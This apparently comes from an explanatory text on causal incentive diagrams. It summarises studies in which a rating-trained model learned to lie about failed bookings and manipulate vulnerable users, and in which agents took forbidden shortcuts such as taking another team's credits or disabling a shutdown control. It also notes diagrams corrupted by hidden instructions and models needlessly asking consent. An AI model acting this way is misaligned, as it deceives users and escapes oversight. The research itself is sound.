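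The two views lead to many of the same predictions about training. If the booking assistant sometimes lies by chance, and lies get better ratings, training will make it lie more often, whatever it cares about. The views differ on actions it has never tried, such as breaking into the ratings database. An optimal agent would do this if that led to better ratings, but a trained one might never consider it. The views also differ on what happens when nobody is rating. An assistant that wants good ratings would have no reason to lie then, while one that has learned to say "booked" would keep saying it. A diagram of the training setup therefore predicts what training will reinforce more reliably than it describes what the finished model wants.

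### Training on simulated ratings

The booking assistant is based on a real experiment. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They updated the model on these ratings after each round of conversations.

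| Setting | What led to good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking | Not mentioning that the tool had failed | To lie about the booking, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if it hadn't tried to book |
| Advice about a risky action | The user doing it and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
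| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The model began to behave harmfully within a few rounds, even though it had only random variation in its own replies to learn from.

In these runs, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then mixed vulnerable users with others who rated good advice highly. Each user's background hinted at which kind they were. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged only them.

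This fits the response incentive on the user's trust. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and give +1 for encouragement and −1 for good advice, while everyone else does the opposite. A model that can't tell the two groups apart maximizes its average rating by giving everyone good advice, which earns 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. A model that can use hints to tell them apart can average 1. The incentive to use the hints is only 0.04 per conversation, so a developer who watched the average rating might not notice anything, but every optimal policy still gives the vulnerable users encouragement instead of good advice.

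Williams and colleagues tried several remedies, which were only partly effective. Adding safety data throughout training did little to stop the harmful behaviour, but it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

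When the researchers gave the trained models a private space to reason, some planned to manipulate the user, but more often the models justified whatever training had rewarded. This fits Turner's account better than the idea of a model that tries to maximise its ratings.

Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected manipulation, and they describe the simulated users in the advice setting as unrealistic. The experiment shows that training can produce the behaviour an incentive analysis predicts, but not how often real users would reward it. A more direct test of the diagram would be to show some users the tool's result before they rate the reply, in which case lying about the booking should no longer lead to higher ratings.

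### Shortcuts in office tasks

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten already trained models on seven realistic computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules normally forbid. In one task, an agent has to keep a budget shortfall from slowing down a cloud service. It can scale services down and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts involve disabling a shutdown control or using someone else's account.

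Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). The table gives the rates for seven of the versions, each based on 210 runs. Some of these rates are calculated from the reported differences.

| Version | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
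| Rules are vague | 6.7% |
| Prompt calls success critical | 1.9% |
| Prompt also says the agent's existence is at stake | 1.4% |
| Shortcut allowed | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |

The two versions that allow the shortcut come close to directly testing an instrumental incentive. Making the shortcut useless for the task while still permitting it lowered the rate from 8.1% to 0.5%. Calling the task critical, which doesn't change what the shortcut achieves, had no effect. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, similarly found that incentives stated only in a prompt had no detectable effect on whether models succeeded at their tasks (p = 0.62).

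But a diagram with task success as the only utility would predict far more shortcuts than the models took. When the official procedure was blocked, an optimal agent with that utility would always have taken a shortcut that worked. GLM-5.1 covered a shortfall of 500 credits by transferring them from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the problem and left the task unfinished. Most runs of this version ended without a shortcut, presumably because developers also train models to follow rules. Anyone drawing such a diagram would have to include that training in the utility, and outsiders rarely know its details.

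The models also differed widely. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. In repeat runs of the blocked version on three tasks with the two Gemini models, 13 of 18 runs included the shortcut. Adding a reminder of the rules reduced this to 4 of 18, as did adding an approved way to report the problem. Only the reporting option gives the agent another way to complete the task, so the reminder must have worked differently. With so few runs, the two changes could still differ considerably in how well they work.

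Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 cases and found clear evidence of a deliberate shortcut in 83. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official procedure first. They found no direct evidence that the models were planning strategically against their users, and they warn against treating the percentages as estimates of risk in real use. Unlike the simulated-ratings experiment, the benchmark can't show which part of training made some models more willing to take shortcuts.

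### Diagrams as prompts and as simulations

In *causal influence prompting*, a language model draws a diagram of its own task. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) give the model functions based on PyCID for adding nodes and arrows, and a check for errors such as loops. They then put a written description of the diagram into the prompt and ask the model to consider the consequences of its options. The model can revise the diagram after each action.

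In one test, a user asks a phone assistant to share their latest message, which contains a verification code. With an ordinary safety prompt, GPT-4o noted the risk and shared the message anyway. When given a diagram with a "Privacy Violation" node, it asked for the user's consent first.

GPT-4o refused 80% of high-risk phone tasks with the new method, 54 percentage points more than with the safety prompt. Without revisions to the diagram, it refused only 37%, because many risks appeared after the task began. On a benchmark of harmful code, the refusal rate rose from 31% to 47%, and revisions made almost no difference. The method roughly tripled the cost of each action. It also made some models ask for consent before reading messages in harmless tasks.

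Causal influence prompting borrows the three types of node and the rule against loops, but none of its steps checks which incentives the diagram admits. The utility nodes are the model's suggestions about what should matter, and may have little to do with the objective it was trained on. The results therefore support using diagrams as an aid to reasoning, but don't support the theorems about incentives. It is also unclear how much the graph contributes, since a plain list of possible consequences might help almost as much. The diagram can also be a weakness, because hidden instructions can corrupt it. Hahm and colleagues saw Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B add incorrect nodes after reading malicious instructions hidden in a message or post.

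Benthall and Lujan adapt the formal models for use in simulating economies and computing systems. Their *structural causal decision model* differs from a structural causal influence model in that earlier variables can limit which options are available, and the modeller can leave some starting variables open for another model to supply.

In an introductory example, a consumer decides how much to spend in each of two periods and can't spend more than she has. Only her savings link the periods, so a modeller can solve the second period for every possible level of savings, then use the answers to solve the first. This takes less computation than solving both together.

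A *structural causal decision process* repeats such a model over time and includes a variable for how much the agent discounts the future. It can also account for the resources the agent's memory uses. Standard models of agents with incomplete information instead assume that agents form beliefs rationally from everything they have observed. The agent still makes the best use of the memory it has, so Turner's objection applies here too.
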